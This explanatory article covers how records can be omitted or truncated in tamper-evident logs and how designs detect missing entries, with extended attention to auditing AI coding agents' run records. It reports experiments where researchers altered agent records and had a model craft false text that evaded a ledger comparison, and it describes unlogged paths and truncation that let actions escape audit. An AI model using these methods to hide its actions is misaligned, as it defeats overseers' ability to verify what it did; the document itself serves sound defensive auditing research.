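# Omission attacks on tamper-evident logs, and designs that make missing records detectable

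## What does a tamper-evident log prove, and what can be missing from it?

A tamper-evident log is a record of events that lets a later reader detect whether anyone has changed its stored entries. Organisations keep such logs to trace break-ins and to satisfy regulators. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) puts the number of US regulations on storing and managing data at more than 10,000. Certificate Transparency, a public system of this kind, helps auditors spot wrongly issued website security certificates. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, starting with a first group of uses in December 2027 (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*).

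A tamper-evident log makes tampering with stored entries detectable. An event that was never recorded has no entry to tamper with, so the log can pass every check and still omit part of what a machine did.

The example used throughout is a server that runs ten computing jobs and should write a log entry for each, recording who started the job, which program ran and for how many hours. An inspector later receives the log and wants to know what the server did.

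### Hashes, signatures and chains

A cryptographic hash function, H, takes a message of any length and returns a short value of fixed length. The same message always gives the same value, and in practice nobody can find two different messages that share one. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the example of handing a friend the hash of a large file on a piece of paper. The friend can then download the file over an unreliable connection and use the hash to check it. Hash functions can become insecure over time. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but researchers broke it in 2017. Its common successor, SHA-256, returns 256 bits.

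A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The signature shows who vouched for the message, but not whether the message is true.

A hash chain links the entries of a log:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is any agreed starting value. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the last hash, h_10, commits to all ten entries and their order. It is called the log head.

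To show what happens when someone edits job 7, we can replace H with a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the hours in the new entry and keeps the last three digits of the result. In this example, the hash after job 6 is 218, and someone later changes job 7 from 40 hours to 4.

| Job | Hours as written | Hash | Hours after the edit | Hash recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40 | 566 | 4 | 530 |
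| 8 | 12 | 974 | 12 | 722 |
| 9 | 5 | 823 | 5 | 059 |
| 10 | 31 | 792 | 31 | 444 |

Editing one entry changed every hash from job 7 onwards. With a hash function this weak, the forger could give job 8 a false 264 hours, which would return its hash to 974 and restore every hash after it. SHA-256 prevents this because nobody knows how to find an entry that produces a chosen hash.

But because H is public, a forger who can rewrite the whole file has an easier option, which is to edit job 7 and recompute the four hashes so that the new chain is internally consistent. The inspector can detect the edit only with something the forger could not replace, such as a signature under a key the forger lacks or a copy of the old head. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, which documents the log software Trillian, likewise says that without a saved history of heads, an operator can recompute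 everything around an altered record undetected.

Four parties therefore matter. The recorder is the software that writes the entries. The log's owner controls the server and stores the file. The verifier, here the inspector, checks the log afterwards. Finally, an outsider may hold a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log head and the number of entries. The checkpoint is useful because the owner cannot alter the outsider's copy.

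### Merkle trees

To check a hash chain against a head, the verifier needs every entry or hash in between. A Merkle tree reduces the amount of data needed. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Since ten is not a power of two, the recorder splits a ten-job log into one tree over jobs 1 to 8 and another over jobs 9 and 10, then hashes their top hashes together to produce the log head.

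An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. For job 7, the proof is four hashes: those of entry 8, the pair 5–6, the group 1–4 and the pair 9–10. The inspector hashes entry 7 herself, combines the result with each of the four hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the head. The proof's length grows logarithmically with the number of entries.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one. Suppose the inspector saved the head when the log had six entries. The log now has ten, and the owner sends her the hashes of the groups 1–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10. Combining the hashes of 1–4 and 5–6 must give the head she saved, and combining all four must give the new head. If both match, the log still begins with the same six entries, and she has confirmed this without reading them.

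Crosby and Wallach designed their version, the history tree, for this repeated checking. The party that stores the log can rebuild the head of any earlier version by treating all later entries as empty, so it can prove that any two heads commit to the same entries up to the earlier head. In a log of 80 million events, a proof that a randomly chosen event was present took up about 3 KB. A hash chain would have needed about 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second to the log on a single processor core, spending most of that time on signatures.

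### Five omissions that pass the check

Hash chains and trees make an edit to job 7 detectable if someone kept the old head, but they don't reveal whether a job was left out of the log from the start.

Suppose the recorder never wrote job 7 and computed the hash for job 8 directly from the hash for job 6. The chain would still verify across its nine entries. This is *non-recording*. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced it in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the run records written by aider, a program that drives an AI model through coding tasks. In 14 runs they made aider leave out the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

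A program can fail to record events without anyone intending it to. The same researchers ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, another such program. When the model asked for several tools at once or passed an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Each record looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate record of the traffic.

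Now suppose the recorder writes all ten entries and the owner then deletes jobs 9 and 10. The remaining log is identical to the log as it stood after job 8, and its head was correct at that point. This is called *truncation*. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested it on a tool that logs permission decisions for coding agents. The tool's check failed when Zhou altered a stored decision but passed when he deleted the newest entries. An outside checkpoint exposed only cuts that removed entries from before it was taken. With a log of 600 entries and a checkpoint taken at 400, the holder could detect a cut to 350 but not a cut to 550.

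*Rollback* goes further than truncation because it reverts the recorder's state along with the file. Suppose the owner restores the server from a copy taken after job 6. The recorder then has no record of jobs 7 to 10, continues from entry 6, and may soon have ten valid entries again, four of them for different jobs. Restoring a backup after a disk failure can cause the same thing by accident. A checkpoint taken after job 8 would expose the rollback, since no consistency proof can connect it to the new log, but one taken after job 5 would not, because both histories contain the same first five entries.

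An eleventh job may also run on a machine that has no recorder. The server's log is still intact, and all ten of its entries are true. The eleventh job took an *unlogged path*, a way to run work that bypasses the recorder.

In the remaining case, the owner shows one inspector a log of ten entries and another a log of nine, without job 7, and signs both heads. Both versions verify. This is a *fork*, and it stays hidden only until the inspectors compare what they were shown. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that a reader who remembers the last head and demands consistency with it forces the owner to maintain the false version permanently. A single comparison with another reader then exposes the fork, and the owner's signatures make it hard to deny.

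Public logs have suffered several of these faults in practice. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. In six, the log signed a promise to include a certificate and never included it. In four, it issued contradictory signed heads, and in one it lost data. Only one of the 23 resulted from a security compromise. Ayer traces most of the others to engineering, mainly unsuitable storage and software that merged entries into the tree some time after accepting them. He attributes two to cosmic rays. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, at least until someone has ruled out accidental causes.

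### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if the entries presented are the ones the recorder wrote, unchanged and in order. It is complete if every event within a stated scope has an entry. Financial auditors draw a related distinction, which Zhao borrows from an international auditing standard, between "occurrence", meaning that the recorded events happened, and "completeness", meaning that every event was recorded. Integrity guarantees neither occurrence nor completeness. For example, the invented sentences in aider's records still had integrity.

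A successful check does not prove that a log is complete. In a constructed case in Zhao's paper, a firm's AI agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log that passes verification and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own record, lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Comparing the two records reveals the discrepancy, which the agent's log alone would not, but it does not establish which explanation is correct.

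Whether a log is complete depends on its stated scope. A log that omits an eleventh job run on another server is complete if the scope is "jobs on this server", but incomplete if the scope is "jobs that this company ran". Someone therefore has to define the scope, and what counts as an event, before the log is checked. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) makes this point about older logging schemes, which protect history once a machine has generated it but don't specify which steps should have generated a record.

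Some systems can prove completeness in a narrower sense. In the history tree, users can flag events as important, and the tree's hashes cover the flags. An auditor who asks for all flagged entries then gets a proof that the list leaves none out. But the proof covers only entries in the log. If nobody logged job 7, the list of important jobs can be provably complete and still lack it. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for signed receipts of what AI agents do, likewise acknowledges that every receipt a search returns can be valid while others are missing, and that the person searching cannot tell.

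Checkpoints can help detect only some omissions. Truncation and rollback remove entries that once existed, so an earlier head may cover the missing entries. Two outsiders can uncover a fork by comparing heads. But if an event was never recorded, or happened on an unlogged path, no head has ever covered it, and all checkpoints of the log would still agree with one another. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) explains that if nobody durably wrote the event, the verifier has nothing to check. The next section sets out Zhao's short proof of this.

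### An intruder who comes late, or an owner who was never honest

Most guarantees in this field depend on when the dishonesty began, and early work assumed an honest start. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity as the property that an intruder who takes over a machine cannot alter, without detection, what it logged before the break-in. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) described a way to achieve this that takes little computation. The logging machine is exposed to attack but usually honest, and it occasionally contacts a second, trusted machine. It protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces that key with a new one derived from it by a one-way function, so an intruder who arrives after job 6 cannot recover the keys for jobs 1 to 6. He can delete those entries but cannot forge substitutes, so the trusted machine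 will detect the deletion at the next contact.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the conference version of the work, acknowledges that nothing can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. It adds that cryptography cannot prevent deletion and can only guarantee that someone detects it, provided the machine eventually communicates with the trusted one.

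An owner who is dishonest from the start is much harder to defend against. She holds every key from the first entry on, and can copy a key before the software erases it. She also decides what the recorder writes. Crosby and Wallach address this case with a model in which nobody ever trusts the party that stores the log. They rely instead on clients and auditors. The clients who submit events ask for proof that their events were added, and immediately pass the signed heads to auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. The design depends on auditing because if the storing party knows that nobody will ever check a particular head, it can alter the entries beneath that head undetected.

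Whether a customer can rely on a commercial log service depends on who is in dispute. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in its customers' cloud accounts, protects its log files with digests, but the customer has to trust Amazon as the operator. That trust is reasonable when the customer suspects an employee, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) observes that the assumption fails once the operator is a party to the dispute.

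In the ten-job server example, whether the history tree protects the record of job 7 depends on who submitted the job. If an outside customer submitted it and demanded an inclusion proof, the owner cannot later drop the entry without contradicting a head that she signed. If the company ran the job for itself, the client and the owner are the same party, so nobody demands a proof and the owner can leave the job out of the log. Every head that the auditors collect is then consistent with the server having run only nine jobs that day.

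## Can anyone tell from the log itself that something was left out?

Usually, no one can tell from the log alone. A careless omission may leave traces, such as an entry that refers to the output of an unlogged job. But if an honest recorder could also have produced the remaining entries, inspecting the log can't reveal the omission. Zhao gives a short proof that this holds for any method of checking. Experiments on the records of AI coding tools suggest that readers also often miss omissions that do leave traces.

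### Two histories, one log

Suppose the owner of a server claims that every job it ran in March was on an approved list. She gives an inspector a signed log with nine entries, all for approved jobs. The log would be the same whether the server ran only those nine jobs or also ran a tenth, unapproved job that the recorder left out. In the second case, her claim is false. Timestamps may not reveal the omission, because a three-hour gap between entries could also mean that the server was idle.

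Zhao treats the inspector's method as a rule that reads the available records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Write R for the records that a history leaves behind and V for the verdict that the rule returns on them. Then:

R(nine jobs) = R(ten jobs), so V(R(nine jobs)) = V(R(ten jobs))

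The rule receives the same input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. A sound rule can return only "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the ten-job history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the nine-job history.

The same argument applies to any history in which the claim is true, whatever the number of jobs. If one unapproved job is added and the recorder skips it, the claim becomes false, but the records that the owner writes stay the same. An inspector who reads only those records cannot tell the two histories apart, so no sound rule can return "supported" from them alone. Even an honest owner who ran only nine approved jobs cannot prove it with her own log, however carefully she kept it.

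Cryptography doesn't change this, because the recorder computes every signature, hash and log head from the entries it wrote. Both histories have the same nine entries, so they have the same head and an outsider's checkpoint of it is also the same. Zhao states as a separate corollary that signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the audited party's own entries cannot justify a verdict of "supported".

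*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a similar argument about missing details. To decide whether protected data left a controlled environment, an investigator must know what kind of data an AI agent sent and whether the channel led outside. A log that records only that the agent sent data contains neither fact, so the investigator can't determine the answer from the log alone. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao's work extends, measures missing events and missing details separately. A log that lists a database call but omits the query and the result scores well on coverage of actions but badly on fidelity of the record.

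### Refuting a claim is easier than confirming it

If the owner's log contained an authenticated entry for an unapproved job, the inspector could reject her claim that every job was approved, even if other entries were missing. Confirming the claim, however, requires evidence that would have exposed any unapproved job.

A claim is harder to refute when the violation is something that didn't happen. In a case Zhao constructed, a firm's policy requires a person to approve each attachment before an email agent sends it outside the firm. The agent sent an attachment to a press address. Its chat interface logged a confirmation, but the approval server, which another team runs, has no approval on file. If that server's log is complete for the period, the email broke the policy and the firm's claim is false. For another email, a storage migration had destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour.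 No surviving record contains an approval, but one may have existed, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable". The auditor should report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping, not as proof of a violation.

An owner who runs an unapproved job does better to leave it out of the log than to record it. Recording it lets the inspector refute her claim, while omitting it leaves the claim undecided at worst. An honest owner's claim can also go undecided if her log has no independent counterpart.

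### What the proof assumes

In Zhao's model, the audited party can omit actions but never records an action it did not take. Real software can break this assumption, as aider did when researchers made it add invented sentences to its records. The impossibility result still holds, because allowing false entries only increases the number of histories that fit a given log. Refutation becomes weaker, however, because an intruder or a software fault could have written the entry for an unapproved job. The inspector would therefore want an independent record that the job ran.

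The model also assumes that independent writers, such as the team running the approval server, accurately record what passes through them and that the audited party cannot forge or alter their records. If such a writer colludes with the owner, the inspector can trust its log no more than the owner's own. If an honest writer loses entries, its remaining records can still expose some violations, but the inspector can no longer use them to rule out others.

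For anyone designing a log, the proof's most important premise is that a violating job could run without changing any independent record. If every job instead had to pass through a scheduler run by another company, and the scheduler logged each one, the ten-job history would leave ten entries in the scheduler's log. The inspector could then tell it apart from the nine-job history. A verdict of "supported" could then be possible, but someone would still have to show that no job can bypass the scheduler.

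Some designs explicitly assume that the software captures events honestly. One is *AuditWeave* (2026), a tamper-evident evidence layer for data-processing work. Under this assumption, it can trace a later alteration to a specific event, but its guarantee doesn't cover events that the software failed to capture.

### What readers notice in real records

The proof covers omissions that leave a believable log, but real omissions might leave a less believable one. Dai and colleagues tested this on the records of harnesses (programs such as aider and SWE-agent).

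An AI model read the source code of sixteen frameworks to check whether any keeps a record that an outsider can verify without trusting the framework, and it had to quote a file and line for every verdict. It found none. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that only the framework itself writes, one of them with a checksum that the same framework computes. A model from a second vendor also found none, though it graded one framework more generously. On a finer scale, fourteen of the sixteen got the lowest grade, meaning they keep no durable record of a session or they rewrite or delete it in normal operation. No human rechecked the verdicts on this particular property, and the audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

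For the main experiment, the researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, twice each, and obtained 115 records that they could alter in one place by removing, changing or inventing a message. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, given the original and the altered copy side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. Each reader then saw one copy at a time and judged whether someone had altered it. Twenty people also took part. Three of them judged each copy, and the majority decided.

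| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Copies with a removed message flagged | Honest originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 39% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 83% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 22% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 35% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the most useful of these readers, but it still missed half of the alterations. It also flagged 5% of unaltered records, so if someone had altered one record in twenty, about two thirds of the records it flagged would be unaltered. Gemini caught far more alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. DeepSeek flagged records with a removed message hardly more often than untouched ones, so it was almost useless for detecting omissions.

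Asking more directly didn't solve the problem. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether the records from the aider runs in which the harness had written a false record were faithful accounts. It rejected all 14 records with an invented sentence. That sentence described a test run, but the record contained no output from it, so the mismatch was detectable. When a reply was missing instead, the model rejected only 7 of 14 records, and it also rejected 5 of 13 honest ones.

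The readers were much better at understanding the runs than at checking the records. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the software fault in 91% of the runs. But all three models overrated their evidence. The share of their citations that they claimed had support beyond the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check found. A confident and correct reading is therefore poor evidence that the record is complete. Stronger models may well spot more of the clumsy alterations, but no model can tell an altered record from an honest one if the two are identical.

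SWE-agent produced such records by accident. In the 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records. Of these, 21 were rejected because the model requested several tools at once and 14 because the arguments were invalid. The researchers could not explain the other two. SWE-agent reported both kinds of rejection to the model in its next request, so the information was available during the run but was not saved.

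Across 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. The number also depended on the AI model. Automatic checks found 4 misleading SWE-agent records out of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. So a recorder that seems complete in testing can start losing events when someone changes another part of the system.

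### Adding a second writer

If the owner's records cannot show whether something was left out, the inspector needs records from someone else. Zhao proposes using official guidance to ask each deployment to name a *second writer*, a party outside the logged party's control, such as the email gateway in Zhao's case, that keeps its own record of the same events.

Dai and colleagues built a second logging system for their harnesses. Every harness has to call the AI model and act on its environment, so they recorded activity at both points. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, and a monitor logged every program started and every file changed. They called the combined record the ledger and kept it outside the harness.

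They then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Their software splits both into units, each being one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call or one tool output. A unit found only in the ledger is an omission, and a unit found only in the record is something the harness invented or changed. Similarly, an inspector with a second record of the server's jobs would look up each outside entry in the owner's log to find missing jobs, and each of the owner's entries in the outside record to find false ones.

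The comparison caught all 28 of aider's false records, none of which aider's own hash chain had exposed. A harder test used GPT-5.5 with three harnesses, and the researchers fixed all the rules before the first run. The comparison reported 64 of 66 alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions. The search for invented or changed text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84, from which SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 honest records with the ledger of a different run, and the rules flagged every one.

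Eliminating false alarms required exemptions to the rules, because harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes between them and the model, such as a final tool output after which the run ends. In an earlier test on 115 honest records, the rules flagged 37 with the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, and 1 with exemptions they added after reading the records. An auditor who applies the method to an unfamiliar format should expect a false-alarm rate closer to the first result until she learns which exemptions the format needs.

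The method adds little overhead. The proxy delayed each call by about a millisecond. The ledger needs to store about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the prototype stored 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

### What the second writer misses

A second writer records only what reaches it. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy never sees it. One of the two missed alterations changed a failed test to a passed one in that last output. The environment-side monitor records whether a program ended with an error, which can expose a false test result, but it doesn't record the program's full output.

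The researchers also gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to add false text that would escape detection. Adding new text failed in all 65 attempts, but repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record worked in all 35, because the rules checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence, not how many times. The researchers then made a one-line repair that let each ledger entry account for only one unit, with an exception for repeated tool outputs. All 50 attempts in a second round failed, but with one harness, the repair caused false alarms on 2 of 21 honest records.

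Another experiment showed why it matters to record at two points. The researchers made a harness report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The proxy therefore logged the false result, and its log agreed with the harness's record. In all 11 runs where this happened, the monitor on the environment side had recorded that the test program ended with an error. The monitor raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

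All of this assumes that the ledger's operator is honest. To test that assumption, the researchers asked the model provider for its own copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. But when they later tried two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. Where no outside copy exists, an operator who controls both the harness and the ledger can make their records agree, so the inspector is again relying on a single party's account.

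Other parties can keep a second record of events. *Notarized Agents* proposes that each online service an AI agent calls sign a statement of what it observed, using a key that neither the agent nor its operator holds. This takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds of computing per call. The scheme fails if every service colludes with the operator. It also produces no record when the agent calls no participating service, so an empty log may mean that the agent was idle or that it was active elsewhere. The paper puts adoption by services in 2026 at zero.

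### When every record is incomplete

Outside records lose entries too. If several parties keep incomplete records of the same events, the overlap between the records can sometimes be used to estimate how many events all of them missed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) adapts a method for counting hidden populations. Suppose one record lists 80 jobs, another lists 60, and 48 appear in both. The first record contains 48 of the 60 jobs in the second, or 80%. If it contains the same share of all jobs, the total is 80 / 0.8 = 100. The two records together list 92 different jobs, so about 8 are in neither.

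The calculation works only if the two records miss jobs independently. Theodoro tested a version of it on replayed sessions of AI agents, while repeatedly shutting down the software that delivered two of the activity logs. A third record came from the system's final state, such as the files and database entries the agents left behind. In the main condition, the 95% interval of the estimate contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, which is too few to establish that the method reaches its 90% target. Without the final-state record, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The two activity logs had lost the same events in the same outages, so comparing them revealed little about what both had missed.

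A second writer therefore needs to fail for different reasons from the first. Two logs that pass through the same network connection are a poor pair, even if different companies own them. In Theodoro's simulations, when the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not reveal, the estimate's interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. An owner who chooses what to hide can create this kind of dependence. The estimate is useful for accidental losses, but it would be a weak defence against such an owner, and the live test included no one trying to evade it.

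### What a design must add to the log

A design must either make the nine-job and ten-job histories leave different records, so that a reader can tell them apart, or prevent the unapproved job from running. The owner's log cannot do either by itself, so the design has to add something to it.

Keeping a record of the log's length outside the log, such as a checkpoint, helps detect truncation. In *Agent Flight Recorder*'s tests on a log of 10,000 events, a plain hash chain exposed tampering at every tested position except the final event. If the recorder must also send a signed message every minute, an outsider can notice when it stops working. Neither measure would expose the unapproved job, because the recorder could skip that job, report a length of nine and keep sending its messages on time.

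A trusted recorder on a path that no job can avoid would expose an omission. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording the activity of AI agents, places recorders at five such points, including every call to a model, every use of a tool and every message to another agent. The recorders keep their signing keys in protected hardware and number the entries on each channel, so a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbers. This works only for channels that have a recorder, and *HANSARD* lists the others as a remaining assumption.

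Another option is to prevent the server from starting a job until it has stored the log entry for that job. Engineers call this *fail-closed* recording. *No Decision Without a Record* notes that several published designs instead write their records in the background or carry on when logging fails.

Someone else can keep a second record without controlling the server, and sometimes without its owner's cooperation. An electricity meter, for instance, might show that the server was busy during hours when its log lists no jobs. But the inspector would still have to find out why the two records disagree.

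These additions often have to be combined. A trusted recorder may log all ten jobs, but if the owner can cut off the last entries before the inspector arrives, someone outside still has to remember how long the log was.

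## How can removal of the newest entries be detected?

One main defence is for the recorder to destroy the secrets needed to authenticate a shorter log, which prevents an intruder who breaks in later from hiding the removal. The other is for an outside party to keep a checkpoint, which also works against a dishonest owner but protects only the entries it covers.

### Why a shortened log still verifies

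Each hash in a chain depends only on its own entry and those before it, so removing jobs 9 and 10 from a ten-job log leaves a valid log of eight jobs. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens AI-assisted genome design for biosecurity risks, notes that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

Computing the chain with a secret key doesn't expose removal of the newest entries, because the values on the remaining entries are still correct and the attacker doesn't have to forge anything. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a log for AI agents in which every link is computed with such a key. In its tests, the check caught all 500 tampering attempts. These covered five kinds of tampering, such as deleting a middle entry or swapping the first two, but none removed the newest entry.

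### A key that changes after every entry

The usual starting point is the scheme of Schneier and Kelsey. It relies on a message authentication code, or MAC, which is a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. Before the first entry, the logging machine agrees a secret key, A_1, with the trusted machine. For each entry e_i, the recorder then computes:

Y_i = H(Y_{i−1} || e_i)

Z_i = MAC(A_i, Y_i)

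A_{i+1} = H(A_i)

The logging machine stores Y_i and Z_i with the entry and erases A_i. The trusted machine still has A_1, so it can derive every later key and check every tag. An intruder who breaks in after job 10 finds only A_11 and cannot forge the earlier entries. Schemes with this property are called forward-secure.

Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to notice any deletion at its next contact with the logging machine. Ma and Tsudik pointed out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) that it can't detect deletion of the newest entries this way. If the intruder deletes jobs 9 and 10, entry 8 still has a correct hash and tag, and the trusted machine doesn't know how many entries to expect. It could know if the recorder wrote entries at a fixed rate, but Ma and Tsudik considered that wasteful for events that arrive unevenly.

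After removing the newest entries, the intruder cannot add anything valid after job 8, because the key for a ninth entry, A_9, no longer exists. The server therefore appears to have been idle ever since, which may be believable for an hour but not for a month.

Ma and Tsudik also found a *delayed-detection* attack. To check the log while it is still on the server, a reader sends the trusted machine only the last hash and the last tag. Suppose the intruder breaks in after job 7. He replaces the entry for job 5 with a harmless one and recomputes the hashes for jobs 5 to 7. He has A_8, so he can produce valid tags for jobs 8 to 10. The reader submits Y_10 and Z_10, they match, and she accepts a log that is missing the real entry for job 5. The old tag on entry 5 is wrong, but nobody finds out until the trusted machine receives the whole log and checks every tag.

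### One running tag for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik's remedy for truncation is to keep a single tag that covers all the entries. They call the technique forward-secure sequential aggregation, or FssAgg. In its simplest form, the recorder does the following for each entry:

m_i = MAC(A_i, e_i)

T_i = H(T_{i−1} || m_i)

A_{i+1} = F(A_i)

Here T_i is the running tag, which starts as T_1 = m_1, and F is another one-way function. The recorder then erases A_i, m_i and the old tag T_{i−1}. After job 10, the machine holds only the ten entries, T_10 and A_11. A verifier who knows A_1 can derive all ten keys, recompute the ten MACs and combine them with F. The result should equal T_10.

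An intruder who arrives at this point and wants to present a log of eight jobs needs T_8. He could try to work backwards from the tag he has:

T_10 = H(H(T_8 || m_9) || m_10)

But this would mean inverting H twice. He could instead try to build T_8 from the beginning, but he would need the keys A_1 to A_8, which he could get only by inverting F. If he leaves T_10 next to eight entries, the verifier computes T_8 from those entries and sees that it doesn't match T_10.

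This protection fails if the intruder can obtain an old tag. Suppose the recorder wrote T_8 into the log file, or a backup happened to include it. The intruder deletes jobs 9 and 10, replaces T_10 with T_8, and the log verifies. Keeping the separate values m_1 to m_8 creates the same problem, since H is public and he can combine them into T_8 himself. A copy of the whole machine made after job 8 contains both T_8 and A_9, so he could even continue the log from there, which only protected hardware can prevent.

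Keeping the individual tags is useful because they let a reader check one entry without processing the whole log. Ma and Tsudik therefore also developed versions in which nobody can feasibly build a new aggregate from those tags.

The simple form also lets anyone who can verify the log forge it, because verification requires knowing A_1. Ma and Tsudik have the recorder keep two running tags with different starting keys, one for readers and one for the trusted machine. A dishonest reader could still deceive other readers, but only until the trusted machine checked its own tag. They also describe a public-key version, in which anyone can verify the log and no reader can forge it. This removes the delayed-detection attack but is slower. On a 2008 laptop, the three signature schemes they measured took between 5.6 and 30 milliseconds per entry.

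None of these versions restrains an owner who was dishonest from the start, since she can save every key and tag.

### Opening and closing entries

An intruder could also delete the entire log and claim that the server never started one. To prevent this, the recorder registers the log with the trusted machine in advance and writes an opening entry. The trusted machine then has a record that the log was started, so at least one entry must exist.

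Schneier and Kelsey also considered that an intruder might delete the log and claim that logging never began because the trusted machine's reply never arrived. In their design, a recorder that gets no valid reply in time must write an entry recording the failure and close the log. A missing log is therefore suspicious even if the network failed.

When closing a log, the recorder writes a closing entry, updates the tag and erases the last key. An intruder who arrives afterwards finds no key, so if he cuts off the tail, he removes the closing entry and cannot write a new one. Without closing entries, a verifier could not tell a log that ended normally from one that an attacker had stopped.

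But a log that is still in use has no closing entry, and a server may run for months without closing its log. An older design by Bellare and Yee divides the log into periods and ends each one with an entry recording how many entries that period contains. This count exposes the removal of entries from within a finished period. But if the intruder removes whole periods from the end, all the remaining counts are still correct.

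### Broken proofs and damaged logs

Some of the public-key versions have been broken. Hartung (2017), in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, described four attacks on three published schemes. Two of the attacks broke BM-FssAgg and AR-FssAgg, the two fastest of the three signature schemes that Ma and Tsudik had measured. All three schemes he attacked had security proofs, but he found errors in them. He did not attack the hash-based tag used in the ten-job example, which is one reason to prefer it where readers can share a secret.

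A running tag is also fragile. If an intruder changes one character in one entry, the tag for the whole log fails, and the verifier doesn't know which entries to believe. He has not hidden the break-in, but he may have made the log useless as evidence of what he did. Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical and Robust Secure Logging from Fault-Tolerant Sequential Aggregate Signatures*, address this by combining signatures into overlapping groups. For six entries, they use four groups:

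- entries 1, 4 and 6
- entries 1, 2 and 5
- entries 2, 3 and 4
- entries 3, 5 and 6

If someone alters entry 1, both groups that contain it fail verification. The other two groups still verify, and together they cover entries 2 to 6. The same holds for any single altered entry. If two entries are altered, the groups that still verify may not cover all the unaltered entries, so a design that must tolerate more altered entries needs more groups. The aim is to store far fewer signatures than there are entries while still resisting truncation.

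### Blaming a crash

Running tags depend on the tag on the disk matching the entries on the disk. The two may not match after a power failure, because operating systems hold recent writes in memory and may save them in a different order. An honest server can therefore restart with a few entries missing and a damaged tag, and a practical verifier has to tolerate this.

In 2017, Erik-Oliver Blass and Guevara Noubir showed how an intruder can exploit a verifier's tolerance of crash damage. The intruder deletes the newest entries, damages the tag and the key, and crashes the machine. The verifier then sees what a genuine crash would have left. Blass and Noubir found that all existing secure logging systems were vulnerable.

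In *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019), the verifier has to treat entries n − c + 1 to n + c as unreliable, where n is the number of the highest entry on the disk and c is the largest number of entries that a crash can destroy. If c is 2 and the server's log ends at job 8, jobs 7 to 10 are all in doubt, and the absence of jobs 9 and 10 is no evidence of tampering.

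Blass and Noubir's first defence, SLiC, encrypts the entries and stores them in a scrambled order, so an intruder who sees the file only once cannot tell which entries are the newest. But Avizheh and colleagues showed that SLiC fails against an insider who can watch the file change after each entry, because he learns where every new entry goes and can rewind the log to an earlier state. Scrambling also makes the log awkward to search, because finding a word means recovering the whole file.

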